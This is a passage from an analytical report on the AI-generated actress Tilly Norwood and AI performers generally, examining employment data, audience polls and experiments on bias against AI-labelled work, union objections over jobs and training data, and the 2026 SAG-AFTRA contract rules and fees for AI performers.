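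Short-form and vertical programming has so far added work in Los Angeles. Online content rose by 16.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to 556 shoot days, and *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* reports that FilmLA connects the growth with this programming. The shoots employ crews and give many actors a new source of jobs in a bad market. These jobs may also be among the easiest to lose to AI, given the small screens, low budgets and very short episodes.

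Background acting is one of the few kinds of work at stake that has been counted, though the count doesn't measure losses. GO-Biz reports that the 170 projects with tax credits represent 212,065 days of work for background performers. At 220 days a year, that equals about 960 full-time jobs, spread over many more people who each work a few days at a time. Productions had already replaced some of this work with digital crowds before generative AI. AI changes the cost of generating a small group, such as a dozen people in a café.

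If producers used AI instead of extras on a tenth of those days, extras would lose about 21,000 days of work, and the monthly employment figures would hardly change. Producers on these 170 projects would need to replace extras on only 2.6 per cent of those days to offset the roughly 5,500 days a year that Particle6's additional people work.

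## Surveys of employers and viewers, and experiments with AI performers

Employment figures measure work already lost, and they barely reflect small losses, such as an extra losing two days' pay. To learn what may happen next, researchers have asked employers about their plans for AI and viewers about what they are willing to watch. Viewers matter as much as employers because Particle6's new jobs will last only if enough people want to see what the studio makes.

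### What executives predicted in 2023

CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024) is an early forecast of AI's effect on entertainment jobs. The consulting firm surveyed 300 executives and managers in six US entertainment industries between 17 November and 22 December 2023, just after the actors' strike. Of these, 120 worked in film, television and animation. The Animation Guild, the union for American animation workers, commissioned the study with three other groups that speak for artists. The sponsors had reason to expect bad news, but the respondents were on the employers' side.

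CVL asked respondents whether they expected AI to consolidate job titles in their division over the next three years, replace them, or do neither. It also asked what percentage of jobs and which occupations this would affect. CVL combined the answers with employment data and estimated that AI would disrupt 203,800 US payroll jobs by 2026. Of these, 118,500 were in film, television and animation, or 21.4 per cent of that industry's jobs.

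A job counts as disrupted when AI leads to a significant number of its tasks being consolidated, replaced or eliminated, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The total could therefore include an editor who keeps her job but does it quite differently. CVL warned that the figure did not necessarily mean 204,000 job losses, though elsewhere in the study it called the same jobs "displaced", which encourages readers to think they would be lost.

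CVL's forecast of 118,500 disrupted jobs in film, television and animation can't be checked directly, because nobody counts disrupted jobs. Payroll employment in US film and video production fell by 47,600 between February 2024, after the strikes, and February 2026. That is 40 per cent of CVL's figure, and the fall had several causes besides AI. The comparison is rough because CVL's category is more than twice as large as the official one, but 118,500 looks too high as a forecast of jobs lost to AI.

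The study can't show whether van der Velden is right about net job creation, because CVL estimated only what would happen to existing jobs. Most respondents said AI had already led to new job titles and roles in their organisations. Some of these may be new posts, and others may belong to existing employees whose titles have changed.

Three-quarters of the respondents also said that AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division. This is hard to reconcile with their answers about adoption. Only 25 per cent of firms had an AI programme in place, and another 47 per cent were planning or just starting one. Since these add up to 72 per cent, at least a few respondents must have reported job cuts at firms with no programme even in preparation. Their staff may have been using ChatGPT informally, or managers may have credited AI with cuts they were making anyway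 in a bad year.

CVL's forecast has little to do with actors. It excludes freelancers, and the film and television executives most often named sound editors and 3D modellers as vulnerable. But 35 per cent of respondents across the six industries expected AI to be used for realistic synthetic actors within three years, and Particle6 was presenting one to the public less than two years later.

Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) describes the large studios as slow and restrictive in adopting AI because of copyright worries and union negotiations, while independents and specialist AI studios have adopted it most aggressively. Several executives told McKinsey that AI output was not yet good enough to cause much disruption. But interest is growing. Hub Entertainment Research (2025) reports that 1,250 people attended AI on the Lot, an industry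 conference, up from 650 in 2023. If independents and specialist studios continue to lead adoption, AI performers will probably appear first at companies like Particle6, which have few existing jobs to cut. Any displacement would then be hard to trace, even though the early hiring would be easy to see.

In November 2025, the research firm NRG surveyed 3,500 US entertainment consumers aged 13 to 64 for *2026 In the Frame* (2026), its report with TheWrap. Asked about AI's effect on the entertainment industry, 49 per cent expected it to destroy jobs and 19 per cent expected it to create them. On actors specifically, 52 per cent expected harm and 18 per cent expected a benefit. Most respondents have no inside knowledge of hiring, so their answers are weak evidence about future employment, but they suggest that van der Velden will find it hard to convince viewers of her jobs claim.

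### What viewers say they would watch

SAG-AFTRA said in its statement on Tilly, quoted by Fortune, that "audiences aren't interested in watching computer-generated content untethered from the human experience". The union based this on "what we've seen" and gave no figures. The New York Sun's *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film* repeated the line in July 2026, when Particle6 announced *Misaligned*.

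Polling began within days of the union's statement. YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) asked 1,106 US adults whether an AI-generated character in a live-action film would increase or decrease their interest in watching it. A few days later, YouGov's *Would you be more or less likely to watch a live‑action movie* (2025) asked 5,382 British adults a similar question about an AI-generated actor playing a character "instead of a human actor". According to Echo Group's summary of the British result, 44 per cent said they would be *much* less likely to watch. NRG asked more broadly whether people would be more or less interested in a film if they found out that it had been created "in part, by AI".

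| Poll | What the viewer learns about the film | More interested or likely to watch | No change | Less interested or likely to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US | It includes an AI-generated character | 6% | 26% | 53% |
| YouGov, Great Britain | An AI-generated actor plays one of the characters | 5% | 21% | 60% |
| NRG and TheWrap, US | AI helped to create it | 28% | 36% | 36% |

The remaining respondents in the two YouGov polls were unsure or gave another answer. YouGov interviewed people in the first days of October 2025, at the height of the outcry over Tilly, so some of the hostility may have been temporary. But wording probably explains most of the gap between these results and NRG's. People who hear that AI helped to make a film may think of explosions or crowd scenes, whereas YouGov asked about an artificial person on screen.

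Wording also makes a large difference within the American YouGov poll. Only 11 per cent found it acceptable to replace all actors with AI-generated characters, and 75 per cent found it unacceptable. When the question described a film in which a person writes the script and AI produces everything the audience sees and hears, 33 per cent found it acceptable and 42 per cent unacceptable. Both descriptions could apply to the same film, since a film with entirely AI-generated visuals and sound needs no actors. Particle6 could therefore win over some viewers by talking about its writers, although that would not help actors.

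Viewers object most to AI in leading roles. In the NRG survey, 64 per cent said it was unacceptable for an AI to play a main character, but 36 per cent objected to AI-generated extras in crowd scenes and 51 per cent accepted them. Opinion on stunt doubles was similar. Audience disapproval therefore protects background performers the least, and they are also among the easiest to replace.

Schomer (2026), in *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV*, found the same pattern in a late 2025 survey of 1,470 US viewers by Luminate, an entertainment data company. Viewers were most uncomfortable with digital replicas and wholly synthetic actors. On balance they were comfortable with AI in sound effects, visual effects, animation and dubbing. For most uses, about a third were indifferent.

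The evidence on younger viewers is mixed. In YouGov's American poll, 59 per cent of adults under 30 said an AI character would put them off, compared with 44 per cent of those aged 30 to 44. Schomer found older viewers more opposed than younger ones, but also found that comfort had fallen among the young since May 2025, most steeply for digital performers. The samples for each age group are small, with only a few hundred people. Luminate's *AI & Media* (2026) found that opinion was most divided among young people, which may explain part of the disagreement. Studios can't assume that opposition will fade as younger viewers replace older ones.

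A studio does not need most people to like the idea of AI performers. Six per cent of American adults is roughly 15 million people, and if even a tenth of them paid to see a cheap film, that would be a large audience. Deloitte found that nearly 40 per cent of self-described fans would accept AI-created entertainment if it were clearly labelled. Fans make up about 80 per cent of consumers and spend 27 per cent more on streaming than other consumers.

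These numbers fit van der Velden's idea of a separate AI genre better than they fit AI performers taking over mainstream films. A studio that replaced the star of a $100 million drama would risk offending half its audience, while a small studio could support itself on the minority who are curious. These polls can help identify where AI performers are commercially plausible, but they can't show how many people will be hired, partly because respondents can say yes without committing to anything.

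### Dislike of the label and dislike of the work

Most of these polls are about films that nobody has seen, so they measure reactions to the idea of AI. Viewers might also dislike what the AI produces. Suppose viewers who don't know how two scenes were made rate the human-acted scene 7 out of 10 and the AI scene 6. The one-point gap reflects the quality of the work. If another group rates the same AI scene 4 when it is accurately labeled as AI, the label has lowered the rating by two more points. Better software can close the one-point gap but may not reduce the effect of the label.

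Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* describes a survey in which researchers asked people to name their favourite work of art. The answers ranged from *The Starry Night* to *Game of Thrones*. The researchers then asked how people would feel on learning that AI had generated the work with no human involvement, "not even real actors in films". More than 62 per cent said they would like it less, 32 per cent said their feelings would not change, and nearly 5 per cent said they would like it more. The survey comes close to isolating the effect of the AI label, because everyone was thinking of a work they already loved, so quality can't explain the drop. But the question was hypothetical, and people are not always good at predicting their own reactions.

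Controlled experiments avoid that problem by assigning labels at random. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche and colleagues showed AI-generated pictures to about 150 people in each of two studies, labelling some as human-made. People rated the pictures with the human label higher. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), by Horton, White and Iyengar, reports a similar result from six experiments with 2,965 people in total. In these experiments, people also thought human-labelled art more creative after comparing it with art labelled as AI-made. If the same is true of acting, the spread of AI performers could make a human cast a selling point.

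Porter and Machery reported two experiments in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). In the first, 1,634 people tried to tell poems by ChatGPT from poems by well-known poets and were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In the second, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities. Those who believed that AI had written the poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14, regardless of who had written them. Those given no information about authorship preferred the AI poems.

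The closest equivalent for an actor's appearance is Nightingale and Farid's *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022). They asked 315 people to tell photographs of real faces from artificial ones, and the participants were right 48.2 per cent of the time. Another 223 people rated the faces for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, giving the artificial ones an average of 4.82 and the real ones 4.48. Viewers are therefore unlikely to reject Tilly based on a still photograph.

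Acting is harder to fake than a portrait or a short poem. A performer has to move, speak and react convincingly for an hour or more, and one odd expression can reveal the use of AI. Cheng (2026) interviewed Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old who saw Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* in August 2026, for *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*. Rampe noticed that an animated segment looked slightly wrong before he realised that AI had made it. Many of the people who criticised Roth on social media were instead responding to his admission that he had used AI, and some of them may never have seen the scene.

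Viewers also overlook AI that works well. In Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), 79 per cent of Americans said they had seen advertisements in the past month that looked as if AI had made them. 49 per cent viewed the use of AI in advertising negatively, and 19 per cent viewed it positively. Respondents could not report convincing AI commercials they had failed to recognise, so they may be forming their opinion from the clumsier examples.

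Audience opinion may protect actors' jobs only until the software improves if viewers object to poor quality, but it could protect them much longer if viewers dislike performances labelled as AI. That dislike matters only if viewers know a performer is AI-generated. In YouGov's American poll, 41 per cent thought they could spot an AI-generated character in a live-action film, and the results with faces and poems suggest that many of them are overconfident. Stat Significant's *How Much AI Will Audiences Accept in Music and Movies* cites another YouGov poll, from February 2025, in which 86 per cent wanted creators to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure rules could therefore affect acting jobs as well as consumers' rights.

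### What audiences have done so far

*AI Commissioner* had reportedly passed 700,000 views on YouTube by early October 2025. That is a lot for a two-minute sketch from a small studio, but many people probably watched out of curiosity about the row over Tilly, which had broken out days earlier. EMARKETER's *AI actress Tilly Norwood won’t be Hollywood’s next big star* described the comments under the video as full of mockery.

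Critics disliked the sketch too. Stuart Heritage found it technically competent but "relentlessly unfunny to watch". William Hughes of The A.V. Club complained of a "hideous" uncanny valley effect, the unease people feel at a figure that looks almost human, and Joshua Wolens of PC Gamer objected to Tilly's exaggerated mouth movements. Heritage's main complaint is about the script, which ChatGPT wrote with van der Velden's help, and better writing would fix it. Hughes's and Wolens's complaints are about the performance. The sketch was made with the tools of mid-2025, so all three reviews are weaker evidence about *Misaligned*.

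TheWrap reports that Lil Miquela, a computer-generated influencer, has 3.3 million followers on TikTok and 2.3 million on Instagram. EMARKETER discusses the popularity of such influencers alongside a YouGov finding that 43 per cent of adults worldwide would not trust an AI influencer. Both can be true, because an influencer can attract millions of people while most of the world ignores or distrusts it. Following an account is also free and takes a second, whereas watching a feature film takes an evening and usually costs money.

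Music is the clearest case of people's behaviour differing from their stated opinions. Schomer reports that Americans who would be less interested in a song if they knew AI had made it outnumbered those who would be more interested by 13 percentage points in May 2025 and by 20 points in November. Yet by late February 2026, the 14 AI acts on Schomer's list had together received about 520 million streams in the US, including 117 million for the most popular, Xania Monet.

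Schomer likens these acts' activity to that of typical emerging artists, so they do not dominate the market. Recommendation software may also have chosen many of the songs for listeners, who often had no way of knowing that AI was involved. Fiona Sturges noted in The Independent that one AI band, The Velvet Sundown, had a million plays on Spotify before the public learned it was AI. So these listeners didn't necessarily change their minds about AI music.

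USC's *AI Actors Enter Hollywood* discusses an older example, Aki Ross, the computer-generated lead of *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* (2001), whose makers hoped to use her in other films. The film lost a great deal of money, and the studio closed. Aki's failure is a warning to anyone planning a career for a digital star, but it doesn't prove that audiences reject artificial actors, because *Toy Story* had already succeeded with a computer-generated cast and many critics of *Final Fantasy* disliked its story. Aki also provided more acting work than Tilly has so far, since Ming-Na Wen voiced her and other people performed her movements.

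Audiences and awards voters have been more forgiving when AI alters a human performance. Duke University describes how the makers of *The Brutalist* used AI to improve Adrien Brody's and Felicity Jones's Hungarian pronunciation, and how *Emilia Pérez* used the same company's software to extend a singer's range. Both films drew criticism online, but Brody still won the Academy Award for best actor, and *Emilia Pérez* won two awards from 13 nominations. We can't infer much about demand for Tilly from either film, because people could still see and admire the actors.

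### Are audiences interested?

Van der Velden replied to SAG-AFTRA that people already empathise with animated characters. This is true. Viewers can be moved by *Toy Story* without believing that Woody is real, which disproves any claim that they can care only about someone who exists.

The comparison with animation is weaker as a defence of AI performers, because viewers of an animated film know that animators and voice actors created the performance, and cartoon characters don't compete with live actors by looking like them. The public seems to care about this difference. In Luminate's survey, the share of people comfortable with AI-generated illustrations in animation was seven percentage points higher than the share who were uncomfortable, while synthetic actors were among the uses that made viewers most uncomfortable. In the NRG survey, 56 per cent said AI actors would never perform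 as well as humans, although 7 per cent thought they already did.

Tilly comes closest to an animated character when a person performs the role through motion capture, as van der Velden did in *Take the Lead*. The comparison therefore works best for productions that use an actor's performance, and much less well when Tilly is generated entirely from written prompts.

SAG-AFTRA's statement is also too broad. Some viewers say they are interested, and millions of people already listen to AI singers or follow artificial influencers. The evidence supports the narrower claim that most people currently dislike the idea of an AI performer in a role a human would normally play. The union's qualification, "untethered from the human experience", also may not apply to a film that people write and direct.

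Being right about audiences would weaken each side's argument about jobs. The union also says that characters like Tilly will put actors out of work, but they are unlikely to replace actors in leading roles if nobody wants to watch them. If van der Velden is right about audiences, her employees' jobs are safer, but other producers have more reason to use AI performers instead of actors.

The union's two claims are easier to reconcile for extras, dubbing and commercials. There, a producer can replace people even if no one wants to see an artificial performer, as long as viewers don't notice or don't mind.

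*Misaligned* should provide better evidence than any poll, since viewers will have to decide whether to spend time or money on it. Even good ticket sales would leave the effect on jobs uncertain. If the film sells a million tickets and 900,000 of the buyers would otherwise have stayed at home, Particle6 has mostly found a new audience, as van der Velden predicts, but if those 900,000 would have gone to a film with a human cast, it has mostly taken an existing one. To tell which happened, researchers would also need to ask viewers what they would have watched instead.

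## The unions' objections and the rules on replacing actors

The actors' unions object to Tilly Norwood for three reasons. They argue that AI performers will put actors out of work, that technology companies trained the software on performers' work without permission or payment, and that AI characters devalue human acting. Van der Velden's claim about jobs addresses only the first objection.

### What the unions said and how van der Velden replied

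SAG-AFTRA raised all three objections in its statement of 30 September 2025, which accused Tilly's makers of "using stolen performances to put actors out of work" and of "devaluing human artistry". TheWrap's *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Rejected by More Acting Unions* reported that Canada's ACTRA and Britain's Equity also objected two days later. Marie Kelly, ACTRA's chief negotiator, said performers had always competed with thousands of others and now faced "synthetic competition" too. She added that a synthetic performer buys nothing and pays no taxes, which is a weaker point because the character's owner still spends the income and owes tax on it. Equity concentrated on consent and called for rules requiring AI companies to disclose whose work they use and to pay for it.

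The American union had not changed its case when Particle6 announced *Misaligned*. Pierrepont (2026), in *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy*, repeated the union's wording from the previous September, including a warning that producers who had signed the union's contract must notify it and bargain before using an AI performer. That warning was out of date, because a stricter contract had taken effect a few days earlier, on 1 July.

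Van der Velden usually responds to concerns about lost work by saying that Tilly belongs in a separate AI genre. In a Hollywood Reporter interview, quoted at length in Celebitchy's *Creator of AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood*, she also said people were losing jobs because of the state of the industry and not because of AI, which fits the employment data. But she expected companies to start dismissing television staff because of AI, saying "that's not there yet but it will happen". Her later statement that "we're not taking anybody's jobs" is consistent with that prediction only if "we" means Particle6 alone.

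Van der Velden answered the complaint about devaluing actors by saying that no AI character "can take away the craft or joy of human performance", according to *SAG-AFTRA Slams Creation Of AI "Actress" Tilly Norwood*. This is a good reply if the union means that acting will matter less as an art, but not if it means that producers will pay less for it, since people can enjoy a craft that no longer earns them a living. She also told The Hollywood Reporter that she didn't expect Tilly to convey emotion like a human yet, but that the technology would get there with good direction. If she is right, producers will have a cheaper alternative to a wider range of actors, and actors will have less power to negotiate their fees.

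### Training data and consent

Van der Velden largely concedes the factual part of the complaint about training. She told Halliwell that Particle6 had built Tilly with publicly available tools and could see little of the data used to train them. "I think we just have to accept" that the software has learned from everyone, she said, adding that the important thing now was a strong AI policy. Particle6 bars its staff from uploading copyrighted material without consent and from mentioning copyrighted trademarks in prompts. Those rules don't affect what Google and other developers used to train the tools.

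The Ankler's interviewer wrote in November 2025 that van der Velden "works only with licensed material". This may be true of the material that Particle6 supplies, but nobody can confirm that the training data was licensed without knowing what it contains. Dominic Lees, who studies AI in film at the University of Reading, called that data a "black box" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood stirs outrage in Hollywood*. He warned that studios using AI are more likely to be sued by people who recognise themselves in the results.

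SAG-AFTRA's claim that the software learned from "countless professional performers" is very plausible, because a program that can generate a convincing actor must have learned from a great deal of footage of people, and professionals appear in much of the best footage. The union has not shown which performers the software learned from.

Van der Velden argues in her defence that learning from people differs from copying one of them. She told The Hollywood Reporter that the software positions pixels according to a text description, and that it doesn't draw on a particular person's data unless the prompt asks for that person. This is broadly right, since image generators don't normally look up a photograph and alter it. However, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered near-copies of about 100 training pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion,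 after concentrating on pictures that appeared many times in its data.

The complaint about training applies even if Tilly's face is wholly original, because the developers used performers' work to build a product that can compete with them, and paid most of them nothing.

So van der Velden could be right about jobs without answering the complaint. Even if all of Particle6's 25 or so additional jobs are new to the industry, an actor in Glasgow whose scenes helped to train a video generator gets nothing from them unless the studio hires her. If developers owe her money, Particle6's hiring doesn't reduce what they owe.

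A defender of AI could answer that the law sometimes allows people to use others' work without permission because the public benefits, and that new jobs are one such benefit. This is a reasonable argument about what the law should permit, but it depends on the benefit being large and on developers being unable to achieve it while paying for the material, and one studio's hiring doesn't show either.

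Van der Velden doesn't rely on this argument. In November 2025 she told The Ankler that developers should properly license and pay for their training data. By July 2026 she was asking people to accept what had already happened. That position is easier on developers, because a policy for the future would not pay anyone for past use.

She also identified a problem with her own remedy. Even if the developers pay, she told The Hollywood Reporter, the people whose work and images they used "won't see any of that money". Screen actors face a serious risk of this because the producer normally owns a film's copyright and would sell the licence. According to Pierrepont, SAG-AFTRA president Sean Astin has argued that people should be credited and paid when their work is used. For that to happen, actors need either a new legal right or a contract that gives them a share.

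Payment wouldn't settle the complaint about jobs either. Even if a developer licensed every frame it used and paid the actor in Glasgow £50, a producer could still use the software to fill a part she would have played.

### The dispute over Tilly's face

Digital Watch's *UK actors’ union demands rights as AI uses performers’ likenesses without consent* reported that the Scottish actor Briony Monroe believes Tilly's makers used her facial features and mannerisms. Equity is supporting her. Van der Velden told The Ankler that it was "not necessarily true" that Tilly was based on people's likenesses, and that her team had tried to create an original character. Resemblance alone can't show who is right, because any realistic face will look like some of the millions of real young women.

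Equity's general secretary, Paul Fleming, responded by planning for tens of thousands of actors to send companies subject access requests. Under British data-protection law, anyone can ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. The union probably chose this method because English law gives people no general right to control the use of their own face.

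The requests could help Monroe if Particle6 kept its prompts and reference pictures, since those would show whether anyone used her name or photograph. The requests are less likely to reveal what is in the training data, because the software developers hold it and it may not be labelled by name. Sending thousands of requests at once would still put pressure on companies, because each request takes staff time to answer.

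### What the 2023 contract required

SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract, which came out of the 2023 strike, did not ban AI performers, but a producer who wanted to use one had to notify the union and bargain over what, if anything, to pay. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported a union warning that hiring an AI actor such as Tilly could breach the contract. Hiring one would do so only if the producer skipped those steps.

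The rules on digital replicas were stronger, because there is a real actor to ask and to pay. A producer who made a replica of an actor during a job generally needed consent to use it in new scenes, and had to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. For a replica that already existed, the producer needed consent but could negotiate any price. A producer who used an invented character only had to talk to the union, and did not have to pay an actor.

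### What became of the "Tilly tax"

SAG-AFTRA proposed a fee for using AI performers, which people in the industry nicknamed the "Tilly tax". As TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* describes it, a production using an AI performer would pay into a fund what it would have paid a union member to play the role. The proposal was still under consideration on 28 March 2026, when Swezey (2026) reported on it in *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters* during a six-week break in the talks.

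The union and the studios' bargaining body, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, reached a deal on 2 May (AMPTP, *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review*, 2026). It contained no such fee. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the fee had been a nonstarter because the studios' use of AI performers was still hypothetical. The agreement, which runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, was approved by 91.42 per cent of the members who voted, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026).

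The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes what the union got instead. Producers agree to a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They also say they do not intend to use an AI performer in a human role that a person would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must follow a strict schedule for notice and bargaining. If they break these commitments, the union can take them to arbitration and seek damages greater than an actor's pay for the role.

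The producer must also show that the AI performer adds value compared with a digital replica of a real actor. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects this rule to narrow the use of AI performers significantly, because he sees little difference between what the two can do. For example, if a stunt is too dangerous for a person, the union will ask why the producer can't use a replica of an actor who has consented. The rule protects actors' pay better than it protects jobs on set, since a replica needs no make-up artist or driver.

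The agreement has two weaknesses. The parties never defined "significant additional value", so an arbitrator will have to decide what it means. And the rules apply only to a character that no human voices, so a producer who generated Tilly's face and movements but hired someone to speak her lines could avoid them. That would create a job for a voice actor, though a smaller one than playing the part.

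The 2026 contract also improved the terms for replicas. The union's day rate is now the minimum price for using an existing replica, and actors earn residuals (payments when a production is shown again) wherever a live performance would have earned them. From July 2027, a producer needs consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language.

The union gained much less on training data. A producer who sells a licence to train a publicly available AI system on union performances must tell the union and, if asked, discuss the terms, including payment "if any". The producer does not have to give the actors a share of the proceeds.

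### How a fee changes a producer's choice

Suppose a producer casting a supporting role compares an actor with an AI performer that would do the job equally well. The figures are invented, and the fee equals the actor's pay.

| Cost | Actor | AI performer, no fee | AI performer with fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's pay, or the fee | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Travel, costume and extra shooting time | $15,000 | $0 | $0 |
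| Generating the performance | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Total | $45,000 | $8,000 | $38,000 |

The AI performer saves $37,000 without a fee and $7,000 with one, so a producer who cares only about cost would use it either way. If the actor's travel, costume and shooting time came to only $5,000, the actor would cost $35,000 in total and would get the part.

The fee cancels out the saving on pay, so the choice depends on whether generating the performance costs more than the other expenses of having an actor on set. As the software gets cheaper, generating the performance is less likely to cost more, so a fee equal to the actor's pay protects fewer roles. A higher fee would protect more.

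A fee could also stop the kind of production on which van der Velden's jobs claim depends. A producer with only $10,000 for the role can't afford the actor with or without the fee. Without it, she can use AI and employ a crew for the rest of the film. If the fee means she needs $38,000, she may cancel the film and hire no one. The union's fee would work best where AI replaces actors and do the most harm where AI makes extra productions possible, and it is hard to write a rule that separates the two cases.

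The arbitration system also creates a cost, but a less predictable one. If the producer in the first example thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an arbitrator will rule against her and award $60,000, her expected cost is $24,000, which leaves $13,000 of the $37,000 saving. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, and if the production had to stand idle for that long, the delay would easily use up the rest of the saving. A producer who starts the process early enough would avoid most of the cost of the delay.

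He told TheWrap that uncertainty "is itself a deterrent". This is probably true while nobody has tested the rule, but the deterrent will weaken if the first few arbitrators side with producers.

### The fee that already exists in commercials

Advertisers agreed to pay a fee for some uses of AI performers a year before the studios refused to pay one. The commercials contract that took effect in April 2025 bars producers from using an AI performer "primarily or materially" to save money on performers, according to SAG-AFTRA's summary (2025). A producer who breaks this rule must pay the union's benefit funds everything a human performer would have earned.

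A producer who follows the rule still pays a charge if at least one human also appears on camera. The charge is 1.5 session fees (a session fee is the basic payment for a day's filming) plus contributions to the pension and health funds. The money goes to the funds, so it supports members' benefits but does not replace the wages of the actor who would have played the part.

Actors in commercials earn most of their money from use fees, which advertisers pay to keep showing the commercial. The union's summary leaves unclear whether the charge includes these fees or only the benefit contributions due on them, and the difference affects how much the charge deters advertisers. Marcus, Isselin and Faro (2025), who negotiated for the advertisers, write in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* that the advertiser pays the contributions that would have been due on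 the use fees, but not the fees themselves.

For a commercial that runs on streaming services for a year, the on-camera use fee is $10,000. Assuming a session fee of $800 and benefit contributions at the full rate of 23.5 per cent, an actor costs $13,338. On the advertisers' account, an AI performer costs $3,832 in union charges, made up of $1,200 for the 1.5 session fees and $2,632 in contributions. The advertiser saves about $9,500, less the cost of generating the performance. If the use fee were also payable, the charge would be $13,832, more than the cost of the actor. On the advertisers' reading, actors would therefore depend mainly on the ban on using AI to save money for protection against replacement.

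If a commercial has no human on camera, the two sides negotiate the contribution. Marcus and colleagues add the words "if any", which suggests it could be zero. An advertiser that replaces its whole cast might therefore pay less than one that keeps a single actor. The union could also demand more in that case, but it has no guaranteed minimum.

The commercials contract restricts AI training more than the film contract does. Producers may not use work done under the commercials contract to train generative AI, or let anyone else do so, without the union's consent.

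### New York's disclosure law and the Academy's rule

New York's law on synthetic performers in advertising took effect on 9 June 2026, six months after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. A business that knowingly uses an AI-generated person in an advertisement must disclose this conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is small compared with the budget of a national campaign.

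The law doesn't restrict whom an advertiser casts or require it to pay anyone. Its effect on jobs depends on how viewers respond to the AI label, and they tend to rate labeled work lower. Some advertisers may hire an actor to avoid the label, particularly if they sell something that depends on trust. The law exempts audio advertisements, as well as advertisements for films and similar works if the AI performer appears the same way in the work itself. A trailer for *Misaligned* would therefore probably need no label.

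The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, has gone further on acting. In 2025 it said that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances, but that it would consider how central a human was to the creative work. Its rules for the 2027 awards limit the acting categories to credited roles that humans demonstrably performed with their consent. A fully generated Tilly can't win an acting award, although *Misaligned* could still compete in other categories if it met the usual conditions.

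It is less clear how the Academy's rule would apply if an actor played Tilly through motion capture. The actor could argue that a human had demonstrably performed the role, and the Academy would have to decide how much of the performance was the actor's. The rule gives a studio that wants an acting award a reason to hire a human performer. It will make little difference to producers of commercials or short dramas, who don't compete for Oscars.

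### Do the rules bind a London studio?

As a London company, Particle6 is outside most of these rules unless it chooses to come under them.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Particle6's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and television contract | In force until 30 June 2030 | Producers who have signed it | Bound only if it signs |
| Commercials contract | In force until 31 March 2028 | Advertisers, agencies and producers who have signed it | Bound only if it signs |
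| New York disclosure law | In force since 9 June 2026 | Businesses that advertise there | Affects mainly its clients |
| Academy's acting rule | Applies to the 2027 awards | Films that enter | Matters only if it seeks an acting award |

There is no public sign that Particle6 has signed a SAG-AFTRA contract. British law also doesn't require the company to use an Equity agreement when it hires British performers.

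If the American contract applies to *Misaligned*, it will most likely be because of the film's human cast. SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to work anywhere in the world for a producer who hasn't signed with the union. If the Hollywood actors whom van der Velden mentioned to Halliwell are members and perform in the film, Particle6 would normally have to sign a union contract for it. It probably wouldn't have to if they are only learning to use the tools.

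Even then, the union might struggle to block Tilly. The new restriction covers human roles that a person would otherwise play, and Tilly's character in *Misaligned* is an AI being. Crabtree-Ireland himself said one reason a producer might want an AI performer is to play a character who "is itself synthetic". The union could reply that human actors have played robots and computers for decades.

A studio that has signed the contract could probably also buy *Misaligned* once it is finished without bargaining over Tilly, because it is the producer using the AI performer who must bargain. If audiences like the film, the large studios could show AI performers without casting any themselves, and the union's contract would give it little power over the companies that make them.
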